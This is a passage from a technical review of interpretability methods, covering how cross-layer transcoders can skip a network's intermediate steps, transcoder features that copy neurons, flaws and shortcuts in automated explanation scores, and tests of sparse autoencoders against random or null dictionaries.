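f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The final value i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

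The team trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed the output of both MLPs perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced the entire reconstruction. Four of them each detected one of the inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four detected cases in which one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

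First-layer features can do this because a single ReLU can recognise a complete input. For example,

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when the inputs are (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. Four features of this kind are enough to calculate i without e, f, g or h.

An attribution graph made from this CLT would show the inputs acting directly on i, with no link from the intermediate values to i, although that link is the network's entire second step. The team also trained separate transcoders for each layer. These recovered both steps, and their second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h.

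The shortcut agrees with the network on all 16 training inputs but not in every situation. The table compares the network with a shortcut made of four features like the one above.

| Situation | Network's value of i | Shortcut's value of i |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs (2, −1, 1, 1), outside the training data | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), with e set to zero | 0 | 1 |

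In a discussion of the work, one commenter asked for a test like the third row and cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange and colleagues welcomed the test but defended a broader standard. Two programs that multiply, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school, would agree on every pair of numbers despite having different circuits.

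The commenter's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs. The fourth row matters in practice because researchers also use graphs to decide what to change inside a network, and someone relying on the CLT's graph would expect i to survive the removal of e. Two methods can give the same output for every possible input and still respond differently when an intermediate step is changed. The difference between methods also matters to anyone asking whether a model worked out an answer or looked it up.

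### Why training rewards the shortcut

CLT training penalises active features much more than additional decoder directions. A TopK CLT limits the number of active features and doesn't penalise extra decoder directions at all. Other CLTs penalise a feature's activity multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder directions. If one feature writes to N layers with a direction of length 1 for each, its penalty is √N times its activity. Using a separate feature for each layer, with the same activity, would make the total penalty N times that activity.

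For two layers, that is 1.41 instead of 2, and for nine layers it is 3 instead of 9. Anthropic's penalty increases the advantage because it uses a function that levels off. If the penalty is the hyperbolic tangent of these lengths, writing to a second layer raises a feature's penalty from 0.76 to 0.89, while a second feature would add another 0.76.

A shallow model usually needs many more features to imitate a deep one, because it has to store cases that the deep model computes. The number of cases can grow quickly, since four true-or-false inputs have 16 combinations and 40 have about a trillion. Lange and colleagues accept that storing the cases in a lookup table may be infeasible in realistic settings, which could force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps.

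Removing the incentive entirely would also be wrong, because the incentive leads a CLT to merge a persistent concept into one feature. A persistent concept and a skipped step can look the same in the dictionary. To tell them apart, the team suggests blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should persist if the layers only reinforce the same concept, and fail if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

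They also propose penalising the decoder direction for each layer separately, so that writing to N layers incurs a penalty of N. They had not tested this, but a commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how activity was spread across the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, though a feature could still skip steps within its range.

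### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs skip steps in language models too, their early layers should be unusually active. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders were trained in nearly the same way, but their activity was roughly even across layers.

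The team then made attribution graphs for dozens of prompts in Gemma 2 2B and measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. The contributions built up steadily through the network with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a CLT.

These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a CLT working as intended. If a CLT uses a single feature to represent a concept that persists across layers, that feature will appear in an early layer and write to many later ones. The Gemma comparison also used dictionaries from different developers, so some of the difference could come from how they were trained.

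The team's most specific example is the MIT licence, a standard text for open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features appeared to combine to produce this answer. One group promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model uses general grammar with a small memorised correction.

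The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" feature connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which identified individual tokens or were active almost everywhere. A researcher who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the text.

The verb features also apply beyond this one licence. The team had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active where expected in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. Moderately reducing their activity changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

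This supports the features' label and their effect, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses them, because the direct path to the output could alone explain the change. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which account is correct. The model may be looking the text up, in which case the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders include a step that the model doesn't perform.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

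Transcoders can also be compared with the network's own neurons, which are certainly part of its computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add beyond these neurons. In recent models a neuron's activity can be positive or negative, so they treated the two signs as separate units. They then kept only the most active units at each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, which made the MLP about as sparse as a transcoder.

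They compared these thinned-out MLPs with transcoders on each layer's reconstruction error and on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the original network's. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons did badly on both measures. They then trained one linear correction to each layer's output. This brought the KL divergence below the transcoders', but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. More elaborate corrections reduced the reconstruction error further without improving the KL divergence.

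The pattern was similar in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the team trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, which ordinary transcoder training doesn't do. But it shows that a replacement model can be worse at every layer's output and better at the final prediction.

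A low KL divergence doesn't establish faithfulness either. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs trained only to preserve a model's outputs send its computation along different paths, and their features change from one training run to the next.

The team also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were only 7.2% of the features in one public transcoder but 53% of the active features. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of the active features in the later layers, and more than half in seven of the transcoders. The share was usually lower in the earlier layers.

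These copies accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's faithfulness as measured by Jacobians. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same similarity, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

The measure itself produces part of that contrast. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron is bound to resemble one of the terms. But the remaining features could have scored higher than they did. If they were useful combinations of neurons, their total should also have resembled the MLP's Jacobian.

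An arithmetic example is less clear-cut than the team suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 87 transcoder features related to addition, of which 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. Removing the 63 lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the team regards them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 may contain information that the model can use when the 63 are removed.

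In two public CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less, with correlations ranging from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The pattern could also arise if a CLT feature combined work that the network spreads over several layers, since such a feature need not match any single neuron.

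Transcoders find things that individual neurons miss. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the team picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair in Gemma 3 4B. The example that activated the feature most contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the example that activated the neuron most almost never did. Some features also seem to separate a neuron's meanings. One neuron was active on both "red" and "transparent", and two transcoder features that partly resembled it were active mainly on "red". The decoder direction of one of these two features was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions (cosine similarity 0.85).

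Such features can describe the text more precisely than neurons do, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the network itself represents them.

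## What does an automated explanation score measure?

An explanation score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity on a particular sample of text. The score depends on how researchers choose and present that sample, but not on what the network does with the feature.

### From examples to a score

The method comes from OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), which published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and released the software.

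They first ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, a language model (the writer) then received 32-token excerpts on which the feature was active. The active tokens were marked, with their strengths listed after each excerpt. The writer produced a short description, and a language model acting as grader used it to work out where the feature would be active in other excerpts. There are three common ways to set the grader's task:

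- **Simulation:** the grader predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- **Detection:** the grader reads whole excerpts and picks those on which the feature should be active. If the description is about the tight end position in American football, it should pick an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.
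- **Fuzzing:** some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the grader judges whether they fit the description. It should accept an excerpt with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked.

Here is an invented simulation example with a single short passage and two descriptions of the same feature.

| Token | Actual activity | Predicted from "the tight end position" | Predicted from "American football" |
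|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tight | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| end | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| caught | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ball | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If a is the actual activity at a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The narrow description scores 48/√(56 × 48), or 0.93, and the broad one scores 24/√(56 × 48), or 0.46. Doubling all the predictions would change neither score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

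The broad description loses points only because the passage contains other football words. If the passage had been just "the tight end", both descriptions would have scored the same. EleutherAI, the research group most of Paulo's team belong to, describes a similar weakness in simulation. A grader given a broad explanation could mark "stop" wherever it occurs and still get a high correlation.

Detection and fuzzing have yes-or-no answers, which researchers can score by balanced accuracy:

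balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive items accepted + share of negative items rejected)

Suppose a test has 20 positive items and 5 negative ones. A grader that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as guessing. A grader that accepts 18 of the positives and rejects 3 of the negatives has a balanced accuracy of (90% + 60%)/2 = 75%.

The scoring methods don't always rank descriptions the same way. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between simulation and fuzzing scores, but only 0.44 between simulation and detection scores.

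### Which part is circular?

Researchers use the feature's encoder twice, once to choose the excerpts for the writer and once to mark the grader's answers. Neither step uses the feature's decoder direction or the network's later layers, so the scores would stay the same if researchers replaced every decoder direction with a random vector or deleted every layer after the one the dictionary reads.

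Even a perfect score therefore supports only a claim about the feature's label on text like the sample, not a claim about the feature's effect or use. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites research in which dictionaries trained on random networks also score well.

An automated explanation score measures whether a feature's activity follows a pattern that one language model can put into words and another can apply. Many things inside a network don't have that property, so a feature is not guaranteed to have a label that fits. If a feature were active on a random half of all texts, for example, no description would predict its activity on new ones. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored well above individual neurons.

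But the test has to use new excerpts, and sometimes it doesn't. When Chen built test items with the current code of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring library, 10 of the 50 active test excerpts for each feature were excerpts the writer had already received. The code draws both sets with the same random seed. This is double dipping, although it affects only part of the test.

The choice of test excerpts can also hide errors, even when none of them overlap with the excerpts used to write the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest examples tended to be concise and specific but fitted its weaker activity less well. Descriptions written from a wider range of examples scored better on average, though some were too broad to be useful. Testing only on the strongest examples, as researchers often do, would have hidden this difference. Their tests used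 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activity, and 100 inactive ones.

A low score can also mislead. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose "intervention scoring". They steer with the feature, have a language model describe the effect, and measure how much more probable a grader finds this description after reading the steered text. This tests a claim about the feature's effect rather than a label for what activates it, so it shares the problems of steering. They note that strong enough steering can make any direction easy to describe, because the model then produces the same few words whatever the prompt. They therefore compare features only at equal steering strength, measured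 by how much the steering changes the model's predictions.

### Passing the test without reading the description

A grader's score is evidence for a description only if the grader couldn't have got that score some other way. Chen checked for other ways to get the score, using the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dictionary features with their descriptions. The main sample covered 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small and 1,001 grading runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

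Each test has 20 excerpts where the feature is active and 5 where it is inactive. Neuronpedia cuts the active excerpts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token, in the centre. The marks in the active excerpts nearly always include the centre token, whereas those in the inactive excerpts are placed by a random sampler and almost never do.

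A rule that accepts an excerpt whenever its centre token is marked can therefore get nearly every item right without using the description or the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Counting the marks worked almost as well, because the inactive excerpts averaged 3.6 marks and the active ones 1.9.

Newer tests on Neuronpedia, for a Gemma 2 dictionary, use longer excerpts in which the peak can appear anywhere. This removed most of the clue that position provided, but the number of marks is still a clue.

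| Balanced accuracy | GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.552 |
| Judge by the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 | 0.794 |

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code and had to infer which version was in use. The positions of the marks in inactive excerpts depend on that inference. If those positions were instead spread evenly at random, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant across runs. The counting rule does not depend on the positions.

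Simulation has similar weaknesses. On the stored excerpts for the first 50 GPT-2 features, predicting activity only at the centre token gave an average correlation of 0.723. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, read the descriptions and scored 0.478 on 49 of these features. OpenAI's older neuron data lists each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions gave 0.160. However, Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data, and GPT-4 had not seen the order of the passages.

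A shortcut in the data doesn't prove that the graders used it. The best evidence comes from the few fuzzing items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. In the first 50 features, each of the three graders saw 11 active excerpts with an unmarked centre, and they accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. Those acceptance rates are at least as high as their rates for excerpts with a marked centre, which ranged from 69% to 79%. The graders also rejected all five inactive excerpts with a marked centre. These results show no sign that they relied on the centre, but the samples are tiny. It is less clear whether they relied on the number of marks, because their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting worked well.

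A model trained on such data can learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model on stored excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, 83% of that score.

The main problem with existing graders is interpreting the size of a score. On these items, a rule that uses no information about the feature scores higher than a balanced accuracy of 0.838, so the 0.5 expected from guessing is too low a baseline. The ranking of features may be more reliable. Jev's scores on the stored excerpts and on more natural text had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test Chen planned in advance did not show that the shortcut distorted the ranking. That test used one grader and 49 features, so it could have missed a partial distortion.

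### Shuffling the descriptions

Chen then removed the positional clue by testing each of the 49 features on 64-token stretches of ordinary web text, usually five with the feature active at a random point and five chosen at random. Guessing the same position for every feature now gave a correlation of only 0.015, even with the best position picked in hindsight.

Jev scored 0.331 on these stretches with the real descriptions. When Chen shuffled the descriptions, so that Jev had to predict each feature's activity from another feature's description, the score fell to 0.013. The real description did better for 46 of the 49 features.

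This result supports automated explanation. Shuffling changes which description goes with which feature but keeps the texts, the grader and the set of descriptions the same. If the score had come from a flaw in the texts or from the grader's habits, it should have survived shuffling. Nearly all of it disappeared, so that part must have come from information in the descriptions about their own features. The circularity of the pipeline did not guarantee this result, because vague or wrong descriptions could have scored no better than shuffled ones.

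Most of the score came from finding the right tokens within a passage. A grader can get a positive correlation just by identifying which passages contain activity, even if it can't locate the activity within them. Chen separated the two contributions and found that 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences between tokens in the same passage.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, also did much better with real descriptions (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019), but it did not clearly beat a rule that used each feature's best position. Even Jev's correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activity.

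Shuffled descriptions are an easy control because most describe something unrelated to the feature. A grader that can reject "dogs" as a description of a football feature may still accept "American football" when the correct description is "tight end". To find such errors, researchers need incorrect descriptions that are close to the correct one.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made 80 artificial features, each with a known rule for when its activity was high, medium or zero. For each feature they wrote a correct description and one kind of near miss, which swapped high and medium. Detection and fuzzing-style methods scored the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. Predicting activity on a numerical scale distinguished the two descriptions for 67. The team's own test, in which a model ranks three excerpts by how strongly the feature is active,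 scored the correct description higher for all 80.

Yes-or-no methods do poorly partly because both descriptions pick out the same excerpts as active. The weakness still matters in practice. For example, if a feature is strongly active on stories about liars and only weakly active when the model itself lies, a yes-or-no score could rate a description that reversed the two strengths as highly as the correct one.

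### Text that should activate the feature

A description can also be too broad, and the usual detection test will rarely catch this. Suppose a feature is described as "watermelon" but is active on only half of the passages that mention watermelon, and on no others. The grader accepts every active excerpt in the test because they all mention watermelon. If one passage in 1,000 mentions watermelon, only about one inactive passage in 2,000 does. A test with 100 inactive excerpts will usually contain none of these, so the description will get a perfect score.

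The missing quantity is sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active on text similar to its known examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured it in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't explain a low count.

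They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Overall, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24. Features with high sensitivity and low scores often looked interpretable on inspection, so some of the disagreement came from noise in the explanation scores.

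The new texts might have been poor imitations. To check, the team asked people to compare texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the excerpts that did activate it.

The 6% figure applies only to 2,061 features from a random sample of 10,000. The team removed the others because they were too rare or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This filtering probably favoured simpler features. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, both in dictionaries of 65,000 to a million features and across seven SAE designs.

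Low sensitivity matters most when researchers take a feature's inactivity to mean that a concept is absent. If a feature described as "harmful requests" fails to activate on some of them, its inactivity is poor evidence that a request is harmless. Such a feature can still have a high detection score.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions more directly in *SAEExplainer*. They had a language model write texts from each description and measured how often these texts activated the feature, which they called generative accuracy. For Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini, it ranged from 16% to 38% across two layers in each of three models. A text can fail to activate the feature because of the description, the feature's low sensitivity or the model that wrote the text.

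In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, better descriptions raised generative accuracy from 21% with the default descriptions to 39% with GPT-5's and 40% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Many of the original failures must therefore have come from the descriptions. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found in early tests that adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the features. They thought some descriptions were too general.

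For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B had a default description about coding syntax and web development, but a text written from that description, about a button in an HTML page, did not activate the feature. A text written from a description that named the programming language Dart and its libraries activated it at 135.5, well above its recorded maximum of 80.6. The default description had some basis, since Dart is often used to build apps, and it could have scored well in a detection test where few inactive excerpts contained code.

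The Dart description came from the team's own system, which they trained to prefer descriptions whose texts activate the feature. The system's generative accuracy was 46% in the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, the highest of the methods they compared. It should have some advantage on this measure because the team trained it on a very similar one, although they tested it on features it had not seen.

### When one model writes and grades

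Researchers often use the same model to write explanations and grade them. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, used Gemini 2.0 Flash for both. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call automated explanation a self-referential loop, and they built a tool to bring people back into it. They still used Llama 3.1 70B to grade descriptions by three models, including Llama itself. They warn that Llama might favour its own descriptions, but did not measure this effect. They think the risk is smaller because the grader sorts excerpts and doesn't judge quality.

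Their argument is partly right. A model that judges essays can reward its own style directly, but in detection or fuzzing the grader is scored only on how well its answers match the feature's recorded activity. A misunderstanding shared by the writer and grader will usually lower the score if the test includes cases where it matters. For example, if both models mistook the "coff" feature from the steering experiments for a coffee feature, a test that included "coffin" would lower their description's score.

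Using the same model to write and score descriptions could raise scores in another way. The model might describe a particular kind of word with a vague phrase such as "technical terms", and then be more likely than a person or another model to apply that phrase to the right words. The score would fairly measure how well that model can use the description, but overstate how useful the description is to people or other models.

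There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. Zhang and Wang paired two writers with two graders on six SAEs, but they did so to check their finding that the features responsible for the largest share of a dictionary's activity have worse descriptions than the rest. The gap in ranking accuracy was 11.3 percentage points when Mistral 7B did both jobs and 18.8 when GPT-5.6 Sol did both. With a different model in each role, it was 3.3 or 4.0 points. The pairing evidently affects the scores, at least for some features. But the team reports only the gaps for these pairings, so readers can't tell whether descriptions score higher when the same model writes and grades them. A direct test would compare average scores for all four pairings on the same features and excerpts.

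### Checking every input

Arithmetic is a rare case where a label can be checked against every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each axis. Each plot shows exactly which of these prompts activate the feature.

The plots exposed mistakes in labels that people had written from ordinary examples. One feature detected additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It had seemed to detect any sum ending in 5, because the sums in the examples all ended in 5. But 1,000 of the 10,000 additions have a sum ending in 5, and at most 200 of those combine a 6 with a 9. A detector of sums ending in 5 would also be active on the rest, such as 7 + 8 and 31 + 4.

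Ameisen and colleagues also show why a feature that reads the two numbers separately could not be a general detector of sums. Its pre-activation, written P(a, b), is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

P(1, 4) + P(2, 3) = P(1, 3) + P(2, 4)

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, such as recognising a 6 and a 9, before another feature can represent the last digit of the sum.

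The wrong label, "sum ending in 5", could easily have received a high explanation score. All the active excerpts would have fitted it, and few randomly chosen inactive excerpts would have contained any addition, let alone 7 + 8. Detecting the error required inactive examples that fitted the wrong label, and the full grid supplied about 800 of them.

The team also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the data. Even the full grid covers only additions written in one format, so it can't show what else activates a feature. Ameisen and colleagues expect mistakes to be much worse for features such as those representing the many shades of refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

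## Do the checks still pass when the dictionary is wrong?

If a dictionary that has learned little or nothing scores as well as a trained one, the score isn't evidence that the trained one has learned anything. Researchers can test for this by running the check on a null dictionary, which is bad by design. They can make one by fixing some of a dictionary's directions at random or by training an ordinary dictionary on a network that has learned nothing.

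The null has to lack the structure that the check is supposed to measure. If it keeps some of that structure, it may deserve a good score.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained networks with four altered versions:

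- **Step 0:** the network as it was before any training.
- **Fully randomised:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- **Randomised except embeddings:** the same, but the network keeps the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- **Control:** the trained network, except that each token's input vector is fresh noise every time the token occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

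For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and graded the descriptions by fuzzing, which means judging whether the tokens marked in an excerpt fit the description. The score was the AUROC, the probability of ranking a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did relatively badly, which agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on one-layer networks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2.

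The control helps rule out the possibility that the graders relied mainly on clues unrelated to the description, such as the number of marked tokens. If they had, the control should have scored well too.

A more likely explanation is that a random network still passes on which word it has read. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

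Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse strengths z are the same, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer MLP seemed to make its inputs sparser, even when those inputs were Gaussian noise. They leave open how much of their main result comes from structure in the text and how much from the random network.

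The features found in random networks fit this account. One was active on the word "trainers" and another on "small". A label such as "the word 'trainers'" would be correct for the first feature, so its high score would be justified. But it would be a mistake to infer from the score that the network had learned a concept.

A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. The team used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature active on only one token and 3 bits for one whose activity is divided equally among eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features there represent more than single words. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way.

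Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against explanation score for individual features in the largest model. In the random networks, features active on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. In the trained network, some such features still fitted their descriptions. The average explanation score did not show this difference. The team treats entropy as a preliminary measure and doesn't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks.

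According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, accepted the results but thought the method of writing and scoring descriptions partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of features of the model.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

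A random network has no known list of true features, so researchers can't use it to measure how many of them a dictionary finds. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions with varying strengths. The team trained four kinds of SAE on the data and helped them by matching their settings to it, giving each 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

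The four designs were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of vectors instead of each one, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For each true direction, the team found the most similar decoder direction and used a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the threshold for a good match.

When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these three dictionaries still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. The data contained enough information to recover the features, since TopK found nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features in each vector leaves less room for alternative solutions.

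In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the others recovered 7–9%. They found almost only the most common ones.

The low percentages partly reflect how unequal the feature frequencies were. Under the distribution the team used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary that recovers 8% of the features may therefore have found directions responsible for more than half of the activity. That could be enough to summarise typical activations, but not to find a rare behaviour. In the equal-frequency test, however, no common features could make up for the missing ones, so good reconstruction clearly did not require the true directions.

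The true features in this test were independent, unlike concepts in language. The team also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, and TopK again did best. With 20 active features, its average best cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the other designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained five designs on the same benchmark, and most had average similarities between 0.56 and 0.79. Chanin matched each decoder direction to a different true feature, so rare features that didn't fit in the dictionary lowered the average less. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest the severity of the failure depends on the settings and the measure.

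### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made three kinds of null dictionary by restricting what an SAE could learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
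- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per dictionary. Besides explanation scores, they used two standard tests. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. Causal editing copies selected feature activities from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

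The paper's headline comparison is close: 0.87 for the null dictionaries against 0.90 for the trained one on explanation scores, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the null scores don't all come from the same dictionary: 0.69 is the frozen decoder's score and 0.73 the soft-frozen decoder's. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features show the differences:

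| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single null dictionary matched the trained one on everything. On sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder's margin above chance was 87% of the trained dictionary's, and the frozen encoder's was 62%.

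The team also compared trained and null dictionaries in two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs for each. The trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two dictionaries are equally good. Overall, then, it is too strong to say that the null dictionaries "match" the trained ones, although the null dictionaries did much better than one would expect if the tests measured only successful feature learning.

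### How much can a soft-frozen direction learn?

The soft-frozen dictionary came closest to the trained one, so the argument depends heavily on whether its directions are almost random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 decoder directions. They conclude that the dictionary must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

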